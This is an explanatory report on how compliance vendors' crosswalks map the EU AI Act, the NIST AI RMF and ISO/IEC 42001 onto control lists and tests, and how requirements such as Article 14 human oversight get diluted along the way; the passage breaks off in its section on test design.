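# How Compliance Vendors' Mappings of Regulatory Guidance Become Working Standards for AI Safety

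## What a crosswalk is and who relies on it

A crosswalk is a table that links the provisions of one document to those of another, such as the articles of a law to the numbered items of a control list. Security and audit teams use crosswalks so that work done for one set of rules also counts towards another. In AI governance, regulators and standards bodies write the documents on one side of the table, usually in broad terms. Businesses that sell compliance software or own private frameworks supply much of the other side. A company that must show it manages its AI responsibly may then work from the vendor's list instead of the law, and its auditor, customers and insurer may do the same. How far this has happened is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how legal provisions change when they are put into the table.

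### From Article 14 to a green tick

Human oversight is a convenient example. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's binding law on AI, requires it for "high-risk" systems, such as those that score applicants for credit. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official wording. Providers, the firms that put such a system on the market, must supply it in a form that lets its overseers do five things: understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

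The Secure Controls Framework, a private catalogue of controls, has mapped the whole EU AI Act to its own list. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* (2026) matches the Act's stop-button clause to control AAT-15.2, which calls for mechanisms to define the criteria, and the responsible parties, for deactivating an AI system that performs inconsistently with its intended use. The mapping labels the relationship "Subset Of", meaning that the clause falls wholly inside the control, and gives it a strength of 10, the highest in the table. If a company loads this control into its compliance software, the software needs a check with a yes-or-no answer. An easy one is whether somebody has uploaded an approved document naming who may switch the system off, and when. With that check, the software would show a green tick beside "human oversight" once the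 document was uploaded, even if nobody had pressed a stop button or found out whether the system has one.

The upload check is hypothetical, but such dashboards exist. Vanta, one of the best-known sellers of this software, advertises an EU AI Act screen that shows evidence as 86% complete and lists test results for each connected service. All tests are passing for Google Cloud and Cloudflare, while AWS and OpenAI have tests "needing remediation."

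In this report's terms, Article 14 is the *source text*, the law, guidance or standard that a crosswalk is supposed to represent. The stop button is a *requirement*, a single thing that the source text calls for, separated out for mapping. AAT-15.2 is a *control*, a specific and usually numbered measure that an organisation says it operates to meet a requirement. The upload check is a *test*, which has a rule for passing. Software that supplies all of this and collects the evidence for an audit is a *compliance platform*, and its seller is the *tool provider*. The loss of demanding content between the law and the tick is *dilution*.

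The Act has no numbered controls, so whoever does the mapping decides how many there are. Vanta tells customers that the Act "spans over 150 controls". *EU AI Act · Reg. 2024/1689*, from the much smaller vendor BrickGRC, lists 24, eight of which cover all the high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15. A customer who passes every control on either list has met that vendor's interpretation of the Act.

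*Criteria* are the benchmarks an auditor judges evidence against, as distinct from the controls the client chose to meet them. The same document can pass under one criterion and fail under another. If the criterion is the wording of Article 14, the auditor of a credit-scoring model has to establish that a person can bring the model to a safe halt, whereas the policy document is enough if the criterion is AAT-15.2. Readers of an AI compliance report should therefore check which criteria were used before looking at how many controls passed.

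An audit can result in an attestation or a certification. An *attestation* is an accountant's signed opinion on a client's statements or controls, such as the SOC 2 report familiar from software purchasing. A *certification* is a certification body's written confirmation that an organisation or product conforms to a named standard. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a separate procedure, conformity assessment, rather than either of these. Providers carry out much of it themselves.

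Tool providers can get this wrong, sometimes by making the law look stricter than it is. According to Vanta's *How ISO 42001 helps with EU AI Act compliance*, high-risk systems "require an evaluation from a notified body", an outside assessor designated under the Act. But a recital to the Act's 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), makes clear that among the stand-alone uses the Act lists as high-risk, outside assessment currently concerns only biometric systems. A provider of a credit-scoring model who relied on Vanta's statement would seek an outside assessment that the law does not require.

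### The three source texts

Most AI crosswalks connect the same three source texts, and they are not the same kind of thing.

The AI Risk Management Framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. NIST released it on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. It describes a process for managing risk under four headings: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Nobody issues certificates of compliance with it. NIST is revising the framework, partly on political instruction. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) now carries a notice that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked the agency with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Mappers will have to redo any crosswalk to version 1.0 once the new text is published.

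ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published jointly in December 2023, governs an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, records and routines for improving them. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts 38 controls in the standard's Annex A, under nine objectives. Organisations can get a certificate, typically valid for three years with annual surveillance audits, and they choose its scope. Vanta advises starting with the areas where AI matters most and expanding later. This is sensible management, but it may leave the product a buyer has in mind outside the certificate.

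The AI Act is a law that governs AI systems according to their intended purpose, and the people who supply and use them according to their role. An employer or a bank that uses somebody else's system is a "deployer", with duties separate from the provider's.

The three frameworks treat human oversight differently. The Act's stop button is a feature of a product, while the nearest item in the NIST framework concerns policies and procedures that define who is responsible for overseeing AI. Yet The Art of Service, a vendor of control libraries, maps its Article 14 control to 14 controls in seven other frameworks, including this NIST item, and tells clients that evidence they already hold is "the starting point here rather than new work". That evidence is a reasonable starting point, but a record of who is responsible for oversight does not give anyone a way to stop the system.

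Dhiman makes a more general version of this complaint, arguing that control-by-control crosswalks obscure differences in legal status, in what each text governs and in what each counts as risk, and that treating a voluntary certificate as proof of legal compliance is "a category error with liability consequences". The article is conceptual and did not measure how often real mappings fail. Dhiman does defend using one control library for all three texts, provided that the organisation judges legal compliance separately from conformity with the other two. Vanta concedes that compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 "doesn't guarantee alignment with the EU AI Act", but puts the overlap between the two at "around 40–50%". Such a number is a *coverage figure*, the share of one text's requirements that another framework supposedly meets.

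### When the Act applies

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, put them back because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment;
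- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I.

Article 14 is among the postponed rules, so in December 2026 it does not yet require any provider to include a stop button, and a green tick beside it is at most a sign of preparation. If a provider has put a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk duties apply to it only after its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act's first prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025.

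Crosswalks go out of date when the law is amended like this. The Secure Controls Framework's mapping, dated 27 March 2026, quotes the old Article 4, which required companies to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff, and marks the matching control "Equal". The Omnibus has since replaced that wording with a softer duty to support the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level, so the control list is now stricter than the law on this point. Vanta's product page still lists obligations as phasing in "from 2025–2027".

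### Who pays whom

Seven parties have a hand in the chain, and most of the money in it comes from one of them.

| Party | Part in the chain | Source of its money |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Writes or enforces the law or guidance | Public funds |
| Framework owner | Maintains a control list and maps source texts to it | Varies: licences, training, assessment fees |
| Tool provider | Sells the compliance platform | Subscriptions from clients |
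| Client | Builds or uses AI and has to show that it does so properly | Sales to buyers |
| Auditor | Examines the evidence and signs | Fees from the client |
| Buyer | Wants proof before signing a contract | Its own business |
| Insurer | Prices the client's risk | Premiums from the client |

The client pays the tool provider, the auditor and the insurer. The buyer may depend on the result more than anyone, but usually pays none of them and sees only what the client chooses to show. Vanta lets clients publish badges and passing controls on a web page for buyers to see, and says that buyers "often skip follow-up questionnaires" when they get the link early.

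Tool providers and auditors also do business with each other. Vanta runs a directory of auditors and displays the logos of several audit firms. It quotes a manager at one of them, A-LIGN, as saying that organisations using the platform halve their audit completion times. An auditor who gets work this way has a reason to accept the platform's controls without questioning them. The people who write crosswalks have interests too. Chaudhary (2025), who offers a mapping of all three source texts in *How Can ISO/IEC 42001 & NIST AI RMF Help Comply*, is chief executive of a company that sells compliance automation. None of this proves *capture*, which means control of a standard's content or enforcement by those who profit from it, at the expense of those it should protect. Mapping is tedious but necessary work, and vendors have the staff and the motive to do it. But they usually disclaim responsibility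 for errors in advance. Vanta, for example, describes its *EU AI Act Checklist* as being for "informational purposes" and refers readers to their own lawyers.

### Official crosswalks, and when a private one is a standard

Public bodies also make crosswalks. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* is a public list that includes mappings by NIST and by government bodies in Singapore and Japan. Private organisations supply others. Microsoft provided the one between the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and BSA, a software trade association, mapped its own framework. NIST staff check that a submission reflects the NIST framework accurately, connects it to a resource that is free to use online, and advertises nothing. They do not endorse the other document or vouch that either text covers the other in full. The list's only entry on the EU AI Act covers the proposal and dates from January 2023, more than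 a year before the Act was adopted. A company that wants a mapping of the current law will not find one there, but vendors offer them.

A *de facto standard* is a benchmark that people must meet in practice although no law or official body requires it. A vendor's crosswalk can be popular without being one. Three tests show whether it is, and a crosswalk can pass one and fail the others.

1. Buyers ask for it by name. A contract that demands ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not count, since it names a source text. A badge that the seller volunteers is weak evidence too: the buyer has accepted it without ever having asked for it.
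2. Auditors test against it without going back to the source text. The place to look is the criteria in the audit report. For dilution this test matters most, because once the auditor stops reading Article 14 there may be nobody left to notice that the stop button has gone.
3. Insurers, regulators or courts accept it. An insurer might grant cover on the strength of it, or a court might treat it as evidence of reasonable care. The AI Act reserves its own formal route, a legal presumption of conformity, for officially adopted texts such as harmonised European standards, so a vendor's crosswalk would have to earn acceptance some other way.

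The last test should be read strictly. Colorado's original AI law recognised the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, as Dhiman notes, until the state repealed and replaced it in 2026. The law accepted the source texts themselves, so a company that had only passed a vendor's tests for them would still have had to persuade a court that the tests were faithful to the texts.

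## Mapping a regulator's text onto a control list

If a company wants a court or an auditor to accept a vendor's tests as faithful to the law, it has to defend the crosswalk first, because the controls and tests inherit its errors. The most careful public instructions for making a crosswalk are in NIST's *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), which explains how to link a document to one of NIST's security or privacy publications. Scarfone and colleagues wrote for security and privacy specialists but expect the method to work for other subjects. NIST hosts the results through its Online Informative References programme, which is meant to express such relationships in a standardised way (NIST, *National OLIR Program*, 2024).

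Their complaint about existing mappings is that many record only that two items are related. A reader cannot tell whether the items are equivalent, whether one helps to achieve the other or whether they merely overlap, and so has to read both documents anyway. A mapper can avoid this by working in five steps:

1. Split the source text into single requirements.
2. Choose a direction: decide whose requirements the other side's controls are supposed to meet, and who will use the answer.
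3. Choose a relationship type for each pair.
4. Record the reason for the choice.
5. Have a second person check the work.

### Splitting the text

*UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) describes in detail how all three AI texts were split into 154 obligations for use in transport systems such as AI-controlled traffic signals: 55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 from the NIST framework. It gives each obligation an identifier, a one-sentence statement and the minimum evidence needed to show that it was carried out. It leaves out eight AI Act obligations on assessment bodies, market surveillance authorities and the procedure for CE marking (a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules), since engineers cannot turn these into controls. This is sensible, but it affects every percentage that follows, because full coverage of the AI Act obligations on the list means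 coverage of only 37 out of about 45.

Whoever maps a text has to judge how finely to split it. Scarfone and colleagues warn that if a document has 1,000 items at its most detailed level, mapping them all may take far too long to be practical. But coarse splitting hides gaps. NIST hosts a crosswalk that pairs whole categories of its AI framework with clauses of ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems. The category Govern 1 has seven parts, on matters from legal requirements to decommissioning. The crosswalk links it to a general clause, one on recording and reporting, and one on monitoring and review. A reader cannot tell which of the seven parts these clauses cover, or whether any clause covers decommissioning.

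### Direction and relationship type

A company that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wants to know how much of the AI Act its existing work meets, while one that prepared for the Act first wants to know how much of the standard it meets. A mapper has to pick one of these questions before judging any pair. Scarfone and colleagues advise also checking the pairs in the opposite direction, because this sometimes reveals relationships the mapper missed.

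They offer four ready-made styles of mapping:

- A *concept crosswalk* records only that two items are related. NIST uses the word more narrowly here than most people, who call any such table a crosswalk.
- A *supportive* mapping records how one item helps to achieve another: as one possible way of doing it, as an indispensable part of it, or as something that must come first.
- A *set-theory* mapping compares the content of two items.
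- A *structural* mapping records which items belong under which headings of a document.

The set-theory style is the most useful for compliance because its five relationship types show whether passing the control also meets the requirement.

| Requirement compared with control | Meaning | Does passing the control meet the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both ask for the same thing | Yes |
| Subset of | The control asks for everything in the requirement, and more | Yes |
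| Superset of | The requirement asks for everything in the control, and more | Only in part |
| Intersects with | They overlap, but each has content the other lacks | Only in part |
| No relationship | They share nothing | No |

Suppose a control requires that a loan officer be able to overrule a credit model's score. Article 14 requires this and also requires that somebody be able to stop the model. The control is narrower than the law, so a bank can pass it without having any way to stop the model. If the control instead requires the ability to do both, plus a monthly drill of each, it is wider than those two parts of the law, and a bank that passes it has met them. A crosswalk that only links "human oversight" in the control list to "human oversight" in the law looks the same in both cases.

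People who combine mappings from different makers can misread the labels "subset" and "superset". NIST compares what two items contain, so it calls the more demanding item the superset. Butt and colleagues compare the ways of complying with each item. A more demanding item leaves fewer ways to comply, so they call it the subset. Both conventions are sound, but a reader who confuses them will mistake the stricter item for the looser one.

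A mapper using NIST's set-theory style must also choose a *syntactic* basis for comparison (the wording), a *semantic* one (the meaning) or a *functional* one (what happens when people carry out the two items). Scarfone and colleagues illustrate this with two NIST items on managing credentials that are almost identical, except that one covers "users" and the other "individuals". The items intersect syntactically but are semantically equal if the two words mean the same thing in their documents. For a safety requirement, the functional basis is usually the one to ask for, because the mapper then has to consider whether the model would actually stop.

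### A crosswalk without reasons

Scarfone and colleagues recommend writing down the reason for every relationship, and having other experts review a representative sample before most of the mapping starts, to limit individual bias and inconsistency. The crosswalk from the NIST AI framework to ISO/IEC 42001, which Microsoft supplied and NIST hosts, lists pairs without relationship types or reasons, so readers can't tell from it how or why the items in each pair are related.

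Govern 1.7, for example, calls for procedures to decommission AI systems safely. Its only counterpart in the crosswalk is B.6.2.6, "AI system operation and monitoring". A company can operate and monitor a system well without any plan for retiring it. The guidance under that heading may mention retirement, but the crosswalk doesn't record why the two items were matched, so anyone who wants to claim credit for Govern 1.7 has to buy the ISO standard and check.

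The crosswalk also contains wrong labels that a second reviewer would have caught. The row for Govern 3.2, on who is responsible for overseeing AI, cites "B.3.2 Management review inputs", but elsewhere in the crosswalk B.3.2 is "AI roles and responsibilities" and management review inputs are 9.3.2. Another row cites "B.2.2 Customers", though B.2.2 is otherwise the AI policy. Microsoft mapped to the final draft of the ISO standard instead of the published edition, and mostly to Annex B, which contains implementation guidance, instead of Annex A, which contains the controls. The two annexes are numbered in parallel, so a careful reader can match the guidance to the controls.

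Scarfone and colleagues recommend bare pairs for pointing people to further information on a topic, and the Microsoft crosswalk serves that purpose reasonably well. A company misuses the crosswalk if it treats a pair as evidence that meeting one item in the pair also meets the other.

Software cannot replace the second person either. Butt and colleagues wrote a program that followed every link in their catalogue and found none broken. But the catalogue cites controls A.12 to A.18 of ISO/IEC 42001, and the standard's Annex A ends at A.10. The program could not detect this error because it checked the links only against the catalogue's own entries. Butt and colleagues plan to test whether independent coders would agree with their classifications, but have not yet done so.

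Updating a mapping has the same weakness. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, maps its advice to 17 outside frameworks. Before the November edition, Soldani checked that every cited standard was still current but, as the book states, did not recheck what each one requires or whether the mapping to it holds. A "last reviewed" date on a crosswalk may mean only that someone checked that the cited standards were current.

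### Article 14, part by part

Article 14 requires a provider to give the people overseeing a high-risk system five abilities, including the use of a stop button. The article also requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, but that rule is irrelevant to a provider of credit-scoring software. The table maps the five abilities to the NIST framework items closest in function. It maps from the Act to the framework because that is the direction needed by a provider that has adopted the framework and must now comply with the Act.

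| The overseer must be able to | Nearest NIST item | Relationship | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it | Map 2.2: document the system's knowledge limits and how people may oversee its output | Intersects with | Documents help understanding but do not let anyone monitor the running system |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on output | None | No relationship | No NIST item names over-reliance |
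| Interpret the output correctly | Measure 2.9: explain the model and interpret its output in context | Intersects with | An evaluation team can do this without equipping the overseer to do it |
| Disregard or reverse the output | Manage 4.1: monitoring plans that include appeal and override | Intersects with | The override need not be in the overseer's hands |
| Halt the system safely | Manage 2.4: mechanisms and responsibilities for deactivating systems that perform inconsistently with intended use | Intersects with | Applies only after poor performance, and does not require a safe halt |

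None of the five is fully met. A second mapper might well dispute the row on over-reliance, since Map 3.4 calls for processes to ensure that operators are proficient, and training for proficiency could include a warning about over-reliance. If the first mapper agrees, that row changes from no link to a partial link, like the other four. Because the reasons for each row are recorded, the two mappers can at least discuss the disagreement.

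The Secure Controls Framework's mapping labels the stop-button clause "Subset Of" control AAT-15.2, which would mean that a company passing the control has met the clause in full. That label looks doubtful. AAT-15.2 closely resembles Manage 2.4, as both concern deactivating a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use. A company can define who may deactivate a system, and on what criteria, without the system having any safe way to halt, so "Intersects with" would be the accurate label.

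NIST's own advice may explain part of the trouble. Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set-theory style where most pairs are equal or one contains the other, with few intersections, as with two versions of the same standard. When a law about products is mapped to a list of organisational controls, "intersects with" will be the accurate label for most rows. Readers learn little from it because it doesn't show how the two items overlap. For the same reason, software can't convert it into a supportive label, as it can the other set-theory labels, so an expert has to look at the pair again.

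### Why links do not chain

If one crosswalk maps Article 14 to the NIST framework and another maps the NIST framework to ISO/IEC 42001, a company might be tempted to combine them and claim that its ISO work counts towards Article 14.

The stop button shows how this fails. It overlaps with Manage 2.4 because both involve switching a system off. In the crosswalk that NIST hosts, Manage 2.4 maps to four ISO items, which cover the system's intended use, documentation for users, technical documentation, and processes for responsible design and development. The link to intended use makes sense because Manage 2.4 mentions systems that depart from their intended use, but a statement of what a credit model is for has nothing to do with a button that stops it. The law's stop button requirement and the ISO item overlap with different parts of Manage 2.4, so the fact that both map to it doesn't mean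 they have anything in common.

Links of the type "subset of" or "equal" can be chained: if a requirement is a subset of one control, and that control is a subset of another, then the requirement is a subset of the last one too. This works only if both mappers compared the items on the same basis and for the same purpose. For supportive mappings, Scarfone and colleagues caution against assuming that A supports B in the same way as B supports C, and tell readers to check the documented purpose of each mapping. A bare list of pairs has no such documentation, so nobody can chain it safely.

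### Counting coverage

A coverage figure depends on how the mapper counts partial matches. Suppose a law has 40 requirements, and a control list fully meets 20 of them, partly meets 12 and does not address 8.

- If any link counts, coverage is (20 + 12) / 40 = 80%.
- If a partial link counts half, coverage is (20 + 6) / 40 = 65%.
- If only full links count, coverage is 20 / 40 = 50%.

All three figures describe the same crosswalk. Only the last is relevant to legal compliance, since a company that partly meets a legal requirement has not met it. The half-credit figure can help a manager estimate the remaining work, but the half is arbitrary because the missing part of a requirement may take a day or a year to supply.

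The Article 14 table produces a wider spread. Four partial links out of five give 80% if any link counts, 40% at half credit and 0% if only full links count. If the second mapper's reading of over-reliance is accepted, all five links are partial and the figures become 100%, 50% and 0%.

Some crosswalk makers say explicitly that any link counts as coverage. *AspisAI* (2026), a scheme for automated compliance monitoring, reports a coverage rate of 88.5% (23 of 26 requirements), where a requirement is covered if it appears in at least one group of mapped items. The rate is a fair measure of how connected the frameworks are, but it doesn't show whether any requirement is met.

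Losses also build up when one mapping is based on another. A vendor may map the law to a general control list, then the list to its own product's controls, and then those controls to tests. If each mapping keeps 90% of the content and the losses are independent, about 73% of the law survives (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the losses are not independent and the texts are of equal size, the share could be anywhere from 70%, if each mapping drops a different part of the law, to 90%, if the later mappings drop only material that did not come from the law. These percentages do not measure the importance of what was lost, which could be a filing deadline or the requirement for a stop button.

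### What vendors publish

Vendors' coverage figures for ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act differ by more than reasonable disagreement about the texts could explain. Vanta estimates a 40–50% overlap. Braidwood, in *ISO 42001 vs EU AI Act*, puts coverage of the Act's high-risk requirements at 70–80%. Braidwood is chief executive of Glacis, which sells software for logging what AI systems do. The Art of Service's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 vs EU AI Act* gives at least three different percentages on a single page.

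| Vendor | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Braidwood | 70–80% | High-risk requirements of the Act; no count given |
| The Art of Service | 100% | ISO controls with at least one candidate link to the Act |
| The Art of Service | 39.5% | Articles of the Act that ISO work satisfies (17 of 43) |
| The Art of Service | 57.9% | ISO controls that AI Act work satisfies (22 of 38) |

The 100% figure appears in the page's header, beside "0" gaps. It measures the share of the ISO standard's 38 controls that link to the Act, not how much of the Act is covered, so it would still be 100% if every control linked to the same article. Lower down, The Art of Service explains that the header counts candidate links before any review, and that the stricter figures differ by direction. It does not explain the "45 compliance gaps" it also reports. These are supposedly ISO controls with no equivalent in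 the Act, but the standard has only 38 controls.

Braidwood's range of 70% to 80% is harder to check. The page compares six areas and rates four as "High Alignment" and two as "Partial Alignment". Coverage would be 100% if partial alignment counts in full, 83% if it counts as half and 67% if it doesn't count, all outside the range. The six areas also omit accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, the subject of Article 15. Braidwood says automatic logging is typically the largest gap, and Glacis has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells logging. The claim may still be right, since the Act requires automatic logs where the ISO standard gives companies more latitude.

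Much of the difference between the two vendors' coverage figures comes from which articles they chose. The Art of Service's 43 articles include rules for notified bodies and standards, which no ordinary company could meet through its ISO work, and coverage in that group is only 16.7%. Coverage in the group on high-risk classification and requirements is 66.7%, close to Braidwood's range.

The mappings disagree, however, on human oversight. Braidwood rates it "High Alignment", adding that the documentation of override mechanisms "may need enhancement". The Art of Service lists Article 14 as a gap. Butt and colleagues take a position between the two. They say that Article 14 specifies how people must be able to intervene, while the ISO standard requires documented management of oversight, and that neither requirement includes the other. Their verdict is the most convincing because they give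 a reason that readers can check against the texts.

Counts of gaps need the same scrutiny as percentages. The *Interactive Compliance Crosswalk Tool*, a free web page covering all three texts, lists 30 mapped controls and five "true gaps", which it defines as obligations with no direct or indirect equivalent in the other frameworks. Four concern legal or institutional matters, such as CE marking, registration in the EU database and enforcement. The fifth is the duty of providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and report to the EU AI Office. Human oversight is not listed as a gap. This narrow definition excludes every requirement that the other frameworks meet only in part, and those are the requirements a company is most likely to miss.

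### Hub frameworks

Mapping every text directly to every other soon becomes unmanageable. The Art of Service advertises 686 frameworks, which make 234,955 possible pairs. A *hub framework*, a control list to which many source texts are mapped, avoids this. One control counts towards several texts, and 686 texts need only 686 mappings. However, any comparison between two source texts then depends on two mappings instead of one, with all the problems of chaining.

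A well-built hub can limit the damage. When Butt and colleagues merge obligations from several texts into one control, they adopt the strictest obligation that a company could carry out. If neither obligation includes the other, as with human oversight, the control has to satisfy both. A company that actually meets such a control meets all the obligations behind it. But the controls become long or very general. One of the 12 in their catalogue combines 18 separate obligations on technical documentation, and Butt and colleagues warn that users must still follow the AI Act's Annex IV for the minimum contents. A company that reads only the control's one-line objective, to keep documentation "sufficient for audit and compliance", will not learn what the law requires the documentation to contain.

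The best-known hubs are in private hands, on different terms:

- The SCF Council maintains the Secure Controls Framework, which is free to download under a Creative Commons licence. The licence does not allow people to distribute altered versions. Cyber Compliance Watch's *Mapping* presents the framework's control mapping as a product of ComplianceForge, a company that sells ready-made security policies.
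- The Unified Compliance Framework is a commercial database. Its owner licenses it to companies and to makers of compliance software. Credo AI, an AI governance vendor, has a separate Unified Control Framework with the same initials.
- The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, owns the AI Controls Matrix, which it published in 2025. Anyone may download it free for non-commercial use, while vendors who want to build it into a product need permission.

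These terms affect who can correct a mistake. A company that thinks "Subset Of" is the wrong label for the stop-button clause can change its own copy of the Secure Controls Framework, but the terms don't allow it to share the corrected version with its customers or auditor, so only the owner can fix the label for everybody. If the mapping is in a commercial database, outsiders may have to pay just to read it.

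### What mapping can and cannot save

Dhiman argues that three differences between the AI texts "cannot be mapped away", however good the crosswalk.

Legal status is the clearest example of what a mapping leaves out. Even if an ISO control matched an article of the Act perfectly, the company's certificate would still be voluntary. No relationship type can express this, because legal status does not depend on what the two texts contain.

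Some of the texts also govern single systems, while others govern whole organisations. A bank may have an excellent oversight policy and still have one credit model that nobody can stop. Dhiman concludes that a NIST activity must appear twice in the bank's records, as an organisational control and as a record for the specific system. This difference seems easier to solve than Dhiman's phrase suggests. A control that requires a separate record for every high-risk system solves much of the problem, and Dhiman's own worked examples take this approach.

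The third difference is in how the two texts treat risk. Under the Act, a credit-scoring system is high-risk because credit scoring is on a list. Under the NIST framework, people measure risk in context, and they may find that a particular model carries little risk when it is used for small loans and a human makes every decision. Both verdicts can be correct. Dhiman advises recording them side by side and never averaging them, because a low measured risk does not release the bank from its legal duty. A crosswalk that converts both into one risk score would hide the conflict.

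Mapping can still be worthwhile because much of the work is the same. All three texts cover risk management, documentation and human oversight in some form. In Dhiman's credit-scoring example, one set of model documentation, bias evaluations, decision logs and impact assessment serves the certificate, internal risk management and the law. Butt and colleagues report a reduction from 37 documents to 20, or 45.9%. In partial deployments, the reduction ranges from 25% to 50%.

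These figures come from a program run on four hypothetical deployments, and Butt and colleagues drew up the list of 37 documents themselves. A company that already shares documents between departments would save less. Nobody counted hours of work, and Dhiman leaves measuring duplicated effort to future research. Braidwood claims that certified organisations reach AI Act compliance 30–40% faster but gives no data. Less duplication is a plausible benefit, and probably a large one for a company facing a dozen frameworks, but its size is unknown.

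### Mappings drafted by language models

Vendors have hundreds of frameworks to connect, which gives them a reason to let language models draft the mappings. There is little published evidence on how accurate these drafts are, and most of it concerns models weaker than the best ones available in late 2026.

Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, tested five models at Japan's AI Safety Institute. Each model compared a British research agenda with nine other AI policy documents under 15 headings and scored their similarity from 0 to 5. Results varied substantially between models, even with identical instructions. Three human experts then scored two of the document pairs. They largely agreed with one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average, enough to turn "partial overlap" into "largely aligned".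 Because the experts worked from summaries written by a model, their agreement does not show that the summaries were right. All five models were open-weight (anyone can download them), and today's leading models would probably do better. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models rather than relying on one.

Simpler methods do worse when nobody reviews their output. Farinha (2026), in *AppSec Core*, connected 31 security and AI documents to a common list of security objectives and practices. A small language model turned each passage into a string of numbers, and software created 18,673 links between passages whose numbers were similar enough. Farinha also made a curated set by reviewing links that scripts had proposed using rules written for each document. In a spot check of 30 links from each set, Farinha judged 63% of the automatic links to objectives wrong, against 17%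 of the curated ones.

The difference is too large to be chance, but the 17% rate comes from only five errors in 30 links, so the true rate for the curated links could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%. Farinha also graded Farinha's own work. Laws were mapped the least precisely. A single rule of thumb assigned their articles to objectives, and Farinha gave every such link the lowest strength. Farinha adds that meeting a linked objective does not prove compliance with the source.

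Models are more useful for narrowing a search. In *SMSI* (2026), a language model trained on security texts suggested NIST security controls for 94 techniques that attackers use. For about 80% of the techniques, at least one of its top ten suggestions matched an existing expert crosswalk. Such a shortlist can save a mapper a lot of reading, but the mapper still has to pick the right control and decide how it relates to the requirement.

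A more basic limitation, which a better model will not remove, is that a similarity score is the same in both directions. A score of 4 out of 5 does not show whether the control is wider or narrower than the law, which is what matters for compliance. Whoever does the mapping has to ask the model explicitly which one is wider.

The Art of Service had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, judge which articles of the Act a company's ISO work satisfies. It then ran a second pass "whose job was to argue against" each of the 88 candidate mappings. The second pass removed none of them, nor any of the 79 in the reverse direction. Either all the candidates were good or the second pass missed bad ones, and the company has published no comparison with human judgements that would show which. It discloses that no practitioner read the mappings line by line, and offers a human review on request.

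In one of the surviving verdicts, The Art of Service finds with high confidence that ISO control A.7.4, on data quality, satisfies Article 10 of the Act, on data governance. Butt and colleagues, however, compared the same two texts and concluded that only the reverse is true. A company that meets Article 10 also meets the ISO data controls, but Article 10 requires specific work that those controls do not, including examining data for bias and identifying gaps in it. A provider who trusted the vendor's verdict could skip the bias examination and still see Article 10 marked as done.

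## Turning a mapped requirement into a pass-or-fail test

A mapping can be correct without specifying what a company has to show to pass. For example, the core requirement of Article 14 is that the people overseeing a credit-scoring system must be able to understand, override and stop it. A vendor can write very different controls for this requirement, all under the heading "human oversight".

### Three controls for one requirement

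| Control | Test | Evidence | Rough yearly cost | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company has an oversight policy and reviews it yearly | Somebody approved the policy within the past 12 months | The document and its approval date | An hour or two of a manager's time | A manager approved a document |
| Named overseers have training on the system | Everyone on the list completed the course within the past 12 months | The list, the course material and completion records | An hour or so per overseer, plus writing the course | Those people finished the course |
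| Overseers can stop the system | In an unannounced drill, the staff on duty halt it within five minutes | A timed system log and a record of what happened to unfinished applications | A day's work for several people, and perhaps an interruption to lending | Those people could stop that version on that day |

The costs are guesses for a medium-sized lender, but their order is unlikely to change. The cheapest control, the policy, is also the furthest from the requirement. It still helps, because staff may hesitate to stop a system if no policy gives them the authority, and a lender without one could pass the drill just because the right engineer happened to be at a desk. None of the three controls tests the override. That would take a second exercise in which a loan officer rejects a score and somebody checks that the lending system follows the officer's decision.

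The policy test closely resembles one that Drata, a compliance platform that competes with Vanta, already uses to check that a company's management reviews its security policies. According to Drata's *Test 39*, the test fails if the company hasn't approved those policies within the last 12 months. To fix a failure, the policy's owner reviews the text, updates the renewal date and clicks "Approve Policy". The software can record the click but can't detect whether the owner read the policy first.

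### The choices a vendor makes

The first step is to choose the test's wording. If the stop button is broken, "Staff can stop the system" fails, but "the company has procedures for stopping the system" still passes. Vendors have a fair reason to prefer the looser wording, because they sell the same control to a bank with one model and a software company with fifty, and it fits both.

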